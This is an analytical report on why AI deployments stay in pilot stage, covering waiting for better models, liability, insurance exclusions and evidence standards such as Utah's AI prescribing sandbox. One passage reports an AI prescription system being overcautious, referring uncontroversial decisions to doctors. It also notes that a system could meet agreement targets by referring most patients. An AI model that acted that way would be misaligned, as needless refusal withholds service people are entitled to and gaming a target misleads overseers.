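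The problem is worse for expensive trials. Suppose a conclusive trial costs £5 million and its result is worth £4.5 million to each of ten retailers. A retailer that pays for the trial alone loses £0.5 million. If the ten split the bill equally, each pays £0.5 million and gains £4 million overall. A trial can therefore be well worth running for an industry even though no company would pay for it alone.

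Free-riding, or waiting to learn from other organisations' trials, has not been shown to stall AI pilots, and some evidence from hospitals suggests otherwise. NHS hospitals that insisted on their own evaluations were repeating other hospitals' work instead of relying on it. Free-riding also better explains why an organisation never starts a pilot than why it keeps one going without deploying it. A retailer that expected to learn from a competitor's pilot would save £0.5 million by cancelling its own.

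A company may keep a pilot going because its staff do not learn how to use a system by reading published results. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models AI adoption on the assumption that a company gets better at preparing data, judging output and handling exceptions only by doing these things.

### Waiting for a better model

In Tewari's model, a company's yearly gain depends on how capable the available AI is and how skilled the company is at using it. The company has three choices:

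- If it deploys now, it pays a large installation cost and starts to benefit at once, but its system captures only part of next year's improvement in AI.
- If it runs a pilot, it pays a small amount and becomes more skilled, then decides next year when it can see how good the new AI is.
- If it waits, it pays nothing and learns nothing, and also decides next year.

Tewari works through some illustrative cases in which today's AI has a capability of 1:

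| Expected capability next year | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When the installed system captures only 20% of the improvement, faster AI progress raises the value of deploying by 0.11 and the value of a pilot by 0.61. Faster progress can therefore make it more sensible to wait. When the company can easily swap in new models, as in the second and fourth rows, it should deploy now.

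Greater uncertainty also makes a pilot more attractive. If the retailer stood to gain £14 million or lose £12 million, deploying would still be worth £1 million, but the perfect pilot would be worth £5.8 million instead of £4.0 million, because the retailer would get the larger gain and avoid the larger loss.

Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and his model contains no data. The model also ends after one year, when the company has to deploy or give up, so it cannot justify continuing a pilot into a third year. A better AI system will be on its way next year too. A company can avoid waiting forever by comparing one year's benefit with the cost of installation. If a system is sure to save £3 million in its first year and costs £2 million to install, the company should install it now, even if it will scrap it in twelve months, because it would have to pay to install next year's system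 either way.

The evidence for this force is better than for the others, though much of it concerns other technologies. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found support for the idea that buyers' expectations of future improvements strongly influence whether they adopt what is on sale. *Investment and Subjective Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2022) studied about 25,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those with uncertainty two standard deviations higher invested about 6% less. They also relied more on rented equipment and temporary workers, which are easier to give up. A small pilot on a monthly subscription gives a company similar flexibility. But a 6% reduction is modest and would not by itself leave many good systems undeployed.

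Tewari cites a 2026 paper by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used AI assistant appeared in late 2022. They interpret this as companies waiting for uncertainty to clear. But the finding is about investment, not AI pilots.

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) interviewed 105 firms in mid-2025, most of them with at least 200 employees. The RBA's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) reports that many were at an early and largely experimental stage of using AI company-wide. The firms were very unsure about the size and timing of AI's effects, partly because of the pace of technological change. They were also unsure where to apply AI, what resources it would take and how governments would regulate it. The RBA did not measure how many firms had put off a decision because they expected better models.

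Other companies see no use for AI. In a survey with 314 responses, the Bank of Canada (2026) found that the most common reason firms gave for not adopting it was that it would not be useful in their operations. These firms have made a decision, rightly or wrongly, and are not waiting for anything.

### How much of the waiting is sensible?

Much of the apparent stalling could be sensible waiting for better tools. For example, the AI tools that slowed programmers in METR's study in early 2025 soon gave way to ones that probably speed programmers up. An employer that let a small group use the tools throughout 2025 would have looked stuck in a survey, but it would have avoided most of the early loss and had experienced users once the tools improved.

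Sensible waiting should be most common where mistakes do serious damage and are hard to undo, which is also where outsiders complain most about slow adoption. A hospital that keeps a diagnostic system in one department for two years may be giving up some benefit to avoid a large and lasting harm. And since a pilot with a dozen users costs little, even a modest chance of learning something useful can justify another year.

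This defence covers only organisations that are learning something or could act on what they learn. Tewari concedes that nobody can tell from the number of pilots a company runs whether it is building useful skills or failing to commit. Adner and Levinthal suggest looking at what the company abandons, because one that really treats its pilots as options should drop projects earlier and more often than others do. By that measure, many companies are doing reasonably well, since S&P Global's respondents had terminated about a quarter of the AI initiatives they had begun in the previous year.

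Another check is whether the organisation tests new models when they come out. If it is holding back for better AI, it has good reason to try each new model on its saved test cases within weeks, because it has been waiting for that information. If three new models have come out since the pilot's planned end date and nobody has tested any of them, the organisation is probably not waiting for better AI.

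## Does uncertainty about who pays for harm keep AI in pilots?

Uncertainty about who pays for harm probably keeps some AI systems in pilot where a rare mistake would be very expensive, but it is unlikely to be the main reason most pilots stall. Hospitals and companies have deployed many AI tools while the law on them was unsettled, and managers usually mention something else first when they explain why projects stall. Where liability does matter, its effect is hard to separate from that of missing evidence, because nobody can price a harm without some idea of how often it will happen.

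### How a loss is divided

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that reads brain scans. The tool misses a bleed, the radiologist who checks the scan misses it too, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

Under negligence law, people and organisations pay if they owed someone a duty of care, failed to meet the expected standard, and caused an injury as a result. The patient could argue that the radiologist should have seen the bleed, or that the hospital failed to monitor the tool. Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defective product causes, often without proof that it was careless, so the patient could also sue the tool's developer.

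Contracts then shift the loss between the hospital and the developer. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a damage cap limits how much a party has to pay. If the developer indemnifies the hospital for errors in the tool's output but caps the amount at €200,000, the hospital still bears €800,000 of a €1 million claim. Xu, Dai and colleagues write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, the losses that follow from a failure, such as a customer's lost business. Insurance may also cover the hospital's or the developer's share, unless the policy excludes AI.

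During a pilot, little of this seems urgent. Patients may have agreed to take part, the system handles few cases, and a person usually checks every output. In production, patients often get only a general notice, the system handles many more cases, and the hospital stops checking every output because doing so uses up much of the saving.

### A €40 saving and a €1 million harm

Suppose the tool saves €40 a case and a serious mistake costs €1 million. Deployment would pay if the tool made one such mistake in every 50,000 cases, because the expected loss would be €20 a case (€1 million ÷ 50,000), but the hospital does not know the true rate.

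| Rate of harm | Expected loss per case | Net result per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | €5 | €35 gain |
| 1 in 50,000 | €20 | €20 gain |
| 1 in 25,000 | €40 | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | €100 | €60 loss |

If the evidence is compatible with any rate from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 10,000, an insurer that prices at the top of the range charges at least €100 a case, and the hospital does not deploy even if the true rate is 1 in 50,000. An insurer that averages over the range charges €52.50 if it considers every loss between €5 and €100 a case equally likely, which is still too much for the hospital to deploy. If it considers each doubling of the rate equally likely, the average falls to about €32 and deployment pays, at least before the insurer adds its own costs and profit.

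The pilot is too small to show that the rate of harm is below break-even. By the rule of three, 500 cases without a harm rule out only rates above 0.6%, and harm at that rate would cost an average of €6,000 a case. The hospital would need about 75,000 cases without a harm to show that the rate is below break-even.

Missing evidence and unsettled liability are therefore largely the same problem here. If everyone knew the rate was 1 in 50,000, an insurer could charge a little over €20 and the hospital could deploy. But a dispute about who pays can still stop deployment. If the developer and the hospital each expect to bear the whole loss, the developer adds €20 to its price and the hospital sets aside another €20. Together they spend the entire €40 saving on covering the same loss twice. A contract that named one payer would prevent this.

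Whether an organisation can bear the risk also depends on its size. If 1 case in 50,000 causes a €1 million harm, a pilot of 500 cases has only a 1% chance of causing one. A small hospital with 5,000 cases a year would save €200,000 annually but have about a 10% chance each year of losing €1 million. The tool would save it money on average, but without insurance the hospital might not be able to afford the loss. A hospital chain with a million cases a year would expect about 20 harms, costing €20 million, and could pay for them out of its €40 million saving.

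The harm rate that the hospital measures in a pilot may also rise afterwards. Suppose one output in 5,000 contains a dangerous error and radiologists catch 90% of these errors when they check every output. Harm then occurs once in 50,000 cases. If they check only half the outputs, they catch 45% of the errors, harm occurs about once in 9,100 cases, and the expected loss per case rises from €20 to €110. Skipping those checks would have to save at least another €70 per case for the tool to break even.

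### Europe's new product liability rules

EU law on injuries becomes clearer on 9 December 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the injured person shows that a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

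Several provisions affect AI pilots in particular:

- A developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.
- Its liability to that person does not shrink because someone else, such as a radiologist, also made a mistake.
- It remains liable for defects that come from software updates under its control, which matters when the underlying model changes every year.
- Supplying a product free of charge still counts if it is a commercial activity, so a free pilot gives the developer no exemption.
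- An organisation that develops a tool for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

A developer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial harm, such as a wrongly refused loan, so most office uses of AI are largely outside it.

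A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The European Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it did not expect governments to agree. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's internal market committee had considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. A patient who accuses a hospital of using a sound tool carelessly must therefore still rely on national law, which varies by country.

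### What North American courts have decided

American law is less settled, and few of the relevant cases involve modern AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside medicine. Plaintiffs often lost because they could not identify a specific design flaw, and showing that the software had made an error was not enough. Many courts were also reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not tangible.

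In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening program had classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave doctors the final decision. A contract between the developer and its customers therefore weakened the position of a patient who had never signed it. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, however, the court upheld a claim against the developer that its confusing drug-management program had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.

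Courts have allowed some claims against AI developers to proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue the maker of hiring software for discrimination, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Both were early rulings on whether a case could continue, so they do not establish that the developers were liable.

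In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known Canadian case, a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. An organisation that deploys a chatbot for customers should therefore expect to be held responsible for what the chatbot tells them, whatever its contract with the developer.

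### Radiologists who overrule the software

An AI tool can also change how jurors judge the person using it. In a 2025 experiment, Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist. In one version the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

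| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it; 50% of scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI, but agreeing with a mistaken one made no significant difference. Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. Jurors who knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms were about as lenient as those who hadn't heard of any AI. Evidence about a tool can therefore reduce a user's legal risk as well as help a hospital decide whether to deploy it.

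Jurors' verdicts can also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, with 282 participants acting as jurors. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist disagreed. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading every scan twice would reduce the time the tool saves.

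Some hospitals may respond by following up every flag. That would lead to many unnecessary scans, since experts in the LungIMPACT trial thought most of the disagreements they reviewed needed no action. But the software also flagged some cancers that the human reader missed, and in an American lawsuit a patient's lawyer could use each of those flags against the hospital.

Participants in both experiments read a short description and answered alone, without the expert witnesses or other jurors who might persuade them in a real trial. The results also depend on the scenario. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier study of 2,000 American adults, which suggested that doctors who follow AI advice to give non-standard treatment may face less legal risk than many assume. None of these experiments measured whether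 hospitals delay deployment because of what jurors might think.

### Insurers exclude AI, and some begin to sell it

Many business insurance policies written before generative AI do not mention it. Insurers call this silent cover, because they may have to pay for AI losses they did not account for when setting premiums. The law firm Jones Day (2026) argues that cyber or property policies may cover even supply-chain disruption caused by AI.

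In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO forms many American insurers use, introduced three standard, optional exclusions that let insurers remove some of this cover from general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley went further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering directors' decisions and professional errors. Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk exclusions, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them. He argues that underwriters who could not limit a risk might refuse to insure the company at all.

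In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to underwriters, so it benefits from concern about gaps in cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

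A small market for AI insurance already exists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re has insured customers since 2018 against model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real data change. In April 2025, Armilla launched liability cover backed by the Lloyd's market, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) followed in July. The comparison is based on what insurers advertise, which may be more generous than what they would pay.

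*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes simultaneous failures as the hardest new problem for insurers and reports that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers a million cases a year, with an average of one harm per 50,000 cases and a cost of €1 million per harm. If the harms are independent, it pays for about 20 a year and rarely more than 30. If they all come from a faulty model update once every ten years, it pays nothing for nine years and then pays for 200 harms at once. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs €200 million available in the bad year.

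Insurers have little claims history for AI, so some rely on tests. AIUC bases its cover on the AIUC-1 standard. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must have outsiders test for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. They also need monitoring and a way to flag risky outputs for human review. Fortune (2025) reported that systems that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as safer cars do.

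ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with a policy backed by this standard. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and it promotes the certificate as a way for customers to move from pilots to production. The announcement gives no failure rate. The tests are designed to make the agent fail, so they can reveal weaknesses but can't be converted directly into a rate of harm. Even 5,835 ordinary cases without a failure would only show that the rate was below about 1 in 1,900, far from the 1 in 25,000 at which the brain-scan tool breaks even. A buyer also needs to check that the certificate covers the model version and tools it will use.

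Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance for each task by what the agent did and what it could damage. In their simulated portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same premium made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial users underpaid by up to $55,000. Using real records of coding agents, they found that intervening before risky actions reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The researchers used their own rules to assign dollar losses because insurers have not published claims data for such agents.

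### Does liability stop many pilots?

Managers seldom name liability as the main obstacle. In S&P Global's survey of late 2024, they named cost, data privacy and security instead. In the NANDA study, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first, and the practitioners whom Pan and colleagues surveyed were far more concerned with technical performance than with compliance. Some of these answers may still reflect concern about liability, because people who fear a data leak are partly worried about having to pay for the harm.

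Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which some 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed AI projects because of possible errors, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for advanced AI. This is some evidence for a liability problem, but companies can also fear errors for other reasons, such as losing customers. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from more demand for AI insurance.

Many AI tools have spread without clear liability rules. Doctors adopted AI note-taking and programmers adopted coding agents before courts had decided who would pay for the tools' mistakes. Most hospitals in England's chest X-ray programme deployed the software even though the training didn't answer doctors' questions about accountability. The immediate payer was fairly clear, because English hospitals pool the cost of negligence claims through a national scheme, but installation still took a year or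 more.

Waymo's driverless taxis fit the liability explanation better. Waymo develops the driving system and operates the service, so it has no human driver to share the blame with and no separate developer to dispute it with. Its taxis moved beyond pilots even though a single mistake can kill someone. But Waymo also had years of evidence and a wealthy parent company, so clear responsibility may not have been the deciding factor.

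Unsettled liability may do more to keep people checking AI than to keep AI in pilots. Xu and colleagues write that organisations retain human sign-off so that somebody is accountable for a costly mistake. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note takes responsibility for it, which lets the hospital deploy the tool without settling the developer's liability. The hospital gives up much of the possible saving because it still pays for the doctor's time, but a survey would count the tool as in production.

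Researchers could use the new EU rules to test whether unclear liability delays decisions about pilots, because the rules clarify who pays for physical injury but not for purely financial loss. If it does, pilots of medical tools should begin to reach decisions faster than pilots of tools for lending or office work. Developers facing more claims might instead raise prices or withdraw risky products, so researchers would need to track prices and withdrawals too. They could also compare pilots at companies whose insurers added an exclusion with pilots at similar companies whose insurers did not.

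### Strict liability, safe harbours and contracts

Strict developer liability would make developers pay for harm from their systems even if they had not been careless. The EU directive does this only in part, because claimants must still prove a defect. Supporters can point out that a developer learns about failures from all its customers and can correct them for everyone. A hospital would also know who would pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that even crude insurance premiums would make developers of the most advanced AI take account of catastrophic costs that they now have reason to play down. It says insurers may struggle to reward careful developers, but premiums should at least discourage activity that is too risky to be worthwhile.

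The main objection to making developers pay for harm is that they do not control how customers use their tools. In the brain-scan example, the expected loss per case is €20 at a hospital that checks every output and €110 at one that checks half. If the developer pays for both and charges both the same price, the careful hospital subsidises the careless one. The developer could require checks in its contract, but it would have to monitor whether hospitals did them. It might also stop selling to hospitals, even where its tool would prevent more injuries than it caused.

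A safe harbour would protect an organisation from some claims if it had followed a recognised standard, for example by testing the tool and monitoring its errors. This would give a manager a clear condition to meet before deployment. But the injuries would continue, and patients would bear the €20 a case unless someone else compensated them. A standard that fell behind the technology could also protect organisations that had done little to prevent harm. Under a weaker version, a court would treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but still consider the other evidence.

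If liability is left to contracts, companies can divide losses according to who can prevent them. Mello and Guha recommend that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for misuse or poor deployment, and they suggest minimum insurance requirements. They thought hospitals could obtain such terms because many developers were competing for their business. However, a small clinic renting a model from a large provider may have little bargaining power. An indemnity also protects a hospital only to the extent that the developer can pay, and one supplier in the English X-ray programme went bankrupt.

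Contracts are probably enough for office tools whose mistakes mainly cost the companies that signed the contract. They protect injured patients and pedestrians poorly, because those people had no part in the negotiation, so the case for developer liability backed by compulsory insurance is stronger there. But even if the law made the developer pay for every missed brain bleed, its insurer would still have to estimate whether the tool would miss one in every 200,000 cases or one in every 10,000. The insurer would find out fastest if hospitals already using the tool shared their records of cases and harms.

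## What would a workable evidence standard look like?

Before a pilot starts, a workable evidence standard would specify which results lead to deployment, redesign or cancellation, who decides, and by what date. Most published standards for AI leave at least one of these unspecified. Utah's rules for an AI system that prescribes acne treatment come close, with numerical targets and a legal time limit, but the first target covers too few patients to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

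### What to fix before the pilot starts

For the insurer's claims assistant, a complete exit rule could fit on one page:

| What to fix | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the other nineteen offices get the assistant for water-damage claims |
| Baseline | Similar claims that adjusters handle without it, chosen at random during the same months |
| Outcomes | Days to settle, disputed decisions, and serious errors that a second adjuster finds |
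| Threshold | Deploy if claims settle at least a fifth faster with no more disputes; redesign if only one holds; cancel if neither does |
| Sample size | At least 120 claims with the assistant and 120 without |
| Time limit | 30 September, with at most one three-month extension |
| Who decides | The head of claims, after the legal department has agreed to the rule |
| After deployment | A monthly check of randomly chosen claims, and a return to full checking if serious errors exceed the baseline |

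The sample size depends on the outcome being measured. If claims take eleven days on average without the assistant, with a standard deviation of six days, about 120 claims in each group would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of a fifth in the average. Serious errors are much rarer, so they require a larger sample. If adjusters make one in 2% of claims and the assistant halves that rate, the insurer would need about 2,300 claims in each group for the same chance of detecting the improvement. The pilot office handles 1,000 claims a year, so filling both groups would take more than four years.

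The table therefore has no threshold for serious errors before deployment. The insurer can add offices to the pilot, or deploy in stages and gather the evidence from the monthly checks. In either case, the insurer should stop early if the assistant makes an error too serious to risk repeating.

Organisations often fail to name the person who decides. For *Scaling Digital Health Innovation* (2021), Hughes, Lennon and colleagues interviewed 18 people, mostly senior managers, about digital health projects in Scotland. It was often unclear who should make the case for national use and who would decide. The regional health boards did not think they had the mandate or the capacity. Teams lost time and morale as a result, even when they believed the evidence was good enough.

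The interviewees also wanted a baseline for the existing service's performance and practical evidence on how to introduce the new one. Projects often lacked this practical evidence, which delayed decisions. A hospital's exit rule should therefore require the pilot team to record what installation took, including the hours of technical work and the approvals.

An exit rule also needs a default. If the head of claims has not decided by 30 September, the licence could end. That might occasionally stop a good system, but the insurer can restart it, and anyone who wants to keep the system has a reason to ask for a decision.

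### Utah's rules for an AI that prescribes

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can work with a profession's regulator to temporarily relax a state rule for one company. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot under such an agreement. An adult with acne fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the company's AI can then prescribe a cream or gel from a pre-approved list. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

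ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
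| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe one physician at the first stage and a weekly sample at the third. The state's account supports the company's version on both points.

The state did set thresholds for leaving the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must agree with at least 95% of a system's decisions, and the system must have missed no "hard stops", the rules that block or refer patients who are, for example, pregnant or under 18. The company says it must also have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval before each move between stages.

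Under the rule of three, zero failures in 100 patients rules out failure rates above about 3%, and zero in 500 rules out rates above about 0.6%. But the agreement target allows five disagreements in a hundred. A system that just meets it could have a true disagreement rate as high as about 10% if tested on 100 prescriptions, or about 7% if tested on 500.

Chance also has a large effect on who passes. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. The table compares a system that truly achieves 96% with one that achieves only 92%, assuming one prescription per patient:

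| True agreement rate | Chance of reaching 95% in 100 prescriptions | In 500 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 79% | 89% |
| 92% | 18% | Under 1% |

The first gate would fail the better system about one time in five and pass the worse one nearly as often. By 500 prescriptions, the target reliably screens out the worse system. The first gate is still defensible for acne cream, because a physician still reviews every case at the second stage and the wrong cream seldom does lasting damage, but it would be too weak for a heart drug.

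Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription was right. Physicians who see the AI's proposal first may go along with it, and a minor disagreement over the strength of a cream counts as much as one over a dangerous choice. Since two physicians review each early case independently, the state could measure how often they agree with each other. If they agree only 93% of the time, it would make little sense to require 95% agreement from the software.

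The hard-stop target has a different weakness. Few patients trigger a hard stop, so a clean record may be weak evidence. If only 25 of the first 500 applicants should have been turned away and the system caught them all, it could still be missing about 11% of such people. In a 2026 framework for AI pilots, Srivastava recommends planting test cases to deal with a similar problem. If the system catches all of 29 planted cases, it very probably catches at least 90% of cases like them, and catching all of 59 raises that figure to 95%. If natural cases make up 1% of applications, it would take about 5,900 applications to get 59 of them. Utah could ask the outside auditors who already stress-test the safeguards to apply as fictitious pregnant patients.

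### What Utah changed after its first prescribing pilot

Nolla's rules benefited from a dispute over an earlier pilot. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the AI office to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected that it had learned of the agreement late. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied with a promise to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. A working group of board members now discusses new proposals with the AI office.

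The state also changed Doctronic's exit rule. At first, the whole pilot could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. This is an improvement because 250 prescriptions without a failure rule out failure rates above 1.2%, while a group that contributed only 50 of them could rule out only rates above 6%. The state removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

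Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Doctronic had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. This is safe but reduces the system's benefit. A system that refers nine in ten patients to a physician could meet any agreement target on the rest. An exit rule therefore also needs a target for how many cases the system handles itself, measured alongside its errors. The penalty for missing that target should not encourage the company to refer fewer patients who need a doctor.

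Utah also settled most of the liability in advance. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability in its user terms for physical, medical or legal harm that its AI causes. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record, and the company must carry insurance that covers the AI or show that it can insure itself. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

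A pilot can last at most three years. The first term can run for up to twelve months, and the state can grant up to two extensions of twelve months each. The old rule applies again when a term ends unless the state extends it. Nolla's first term ends on 5 October 2027.

Utah's published gates govern movement between the stages of the pilot, but no rule covers the last step, from pilot to permanent use. For that, the legislature or the regulator would have to change the underlying rule, and a system could meet every target and still lapse because neither had acted. The AI office reports to legislators every November, which at least gives them a regular occasion to consider the change.

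### When "extend" is the default

Srivastava's framework has no such time limit. It holds that an organisation should approve a system for a particular amount of authority and volume of work. Software that recommends refunds to staff, software that pays each refund after a person approves it, and software that pays refunds by itself are three separate proposals, and evidence from a closely supervised version never counts towards a less supervised one.

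Each proposal faces two tests. The risk test covers how often the system fails, how well people can control it and how bad the consequences would be. The value test has four ascending levels of evidence: benchmark results, use in a pilot, a controlled comparison, and savings recorded in the accounts. Proposals with larger projected benefits need a higher level of evidence.

The framework then applies its rules in order. An absolute bar, such as having no legal basis for using the data, stops the proposal. A veto on safety grounds sends it back for redesign. Failing the value test leads to redesign or cancellation, and failing the risk test leads to redesign. Passing both leads to scaling. In nearly every other case, the pilot continues. Srivastava tried this on invented examples:

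| System | Value test | Risk test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends refunds to staff | Passes, gaining about $465,000 a year | Passes | Scale |
| Pays refunds that staff have approved | Too little evidence for the planned volume | Fails | Redesign |
| Pays refunds by itself, up to a limit | Too little evidence, since it has made no real payments | Fails | Redesign |
| Answers staff questions | Fails, losing about $162,000 a year | Too little evidence | Redesign |
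| Reconciles accounts | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Extend the pilot |

The fourth system performed well and staff used it, so users might have recommended it in a survey. The separate value test is useful because it detected the loss.

The last row shows how a pilot could continue forever. The best estimate is that the reconciliation system loses $107,000 a year, with a range from a loss of $236,000 to a gain of $22,000. The framework still extends the pilot, because its rules require a controlled comparison and the estimate comes from a before-and-after one. If the extension uses another before-and-after comparison, the decision will be the same next year.

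The framework's treatment of scale creates a second trap. In the payment example, the organisation could hire enough reviewers to check 1,451 of the 1,644 daily cases. If they catch 85% of the unsafe payments they see, expected losses are just under the $300,000 limit. Suppose the reviewers in the small pilot caught all 59 planted unsafe payments. The framework still caps the credited catch rate at the planned 85%, and in one of Srivastava's cases it multiplies that by another 0.85 because the pilot was smaller than the full operation. This lowers the credited rate to 72% and raises the expected loss to about $435,000, so the decision is to extend. Adding another thousand planted cases to the same small pilot would not change the credited rate.

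A short test at full volume would solve this. When the 59 planted cases are part of a workload of 1,644 a day, the pilot meets the framework's standard for scaling. But the word "extend" doesn't indicate that the pilot needs a different test, so someone has to notice this themselves.

Anyone who wants to extend a pilot should name the missing evidence, the test that will supply it and the result that would change the decision. If they can't name all three, the pilot should end. Utah's limit of two extensions would be a sensible backstop. Srivastava acknowledges that the thresholds still need testing in real organisations, and they may prove too strict or too lax.

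### What existing standards require

Several public bodies already publish standards for testing AI, though they were written for different purposes:

| Standard | Who it applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US device clearance | Companies selling medical devices | Evidence that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale |
| NICE's evidence standards framework | Digital health products for the NHS | Evidence that increases with the product's risk, including a plan to measure performance in use |
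| NICE's early value assessment | Promising products with little evidence | A list of gaps to fill while the NHS uses the product under conditions |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | US health organisations, voluntarily | Governance, local checks for risk and bias, monitoring and reports of safety problems |
| NIST's testing programme | AI developers and users, voluntarily | Tests of the model, deliberate attempts to break it, and trials with ordinary users |
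| Singapore's assurance pilot | Organisations using generative AI, voluntarily | Tests by an outside firm of the whole application in its setting |

US device clearance has the most legal force, because a company generally cannot sell a device that needs clearance until it gets it. Clearance determines whether a product may be sold, but a hospital still has to find out whether the product helps its own patients. Utah cannot waive this federal requirement. In the ASCO AI in Oncology article, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began.

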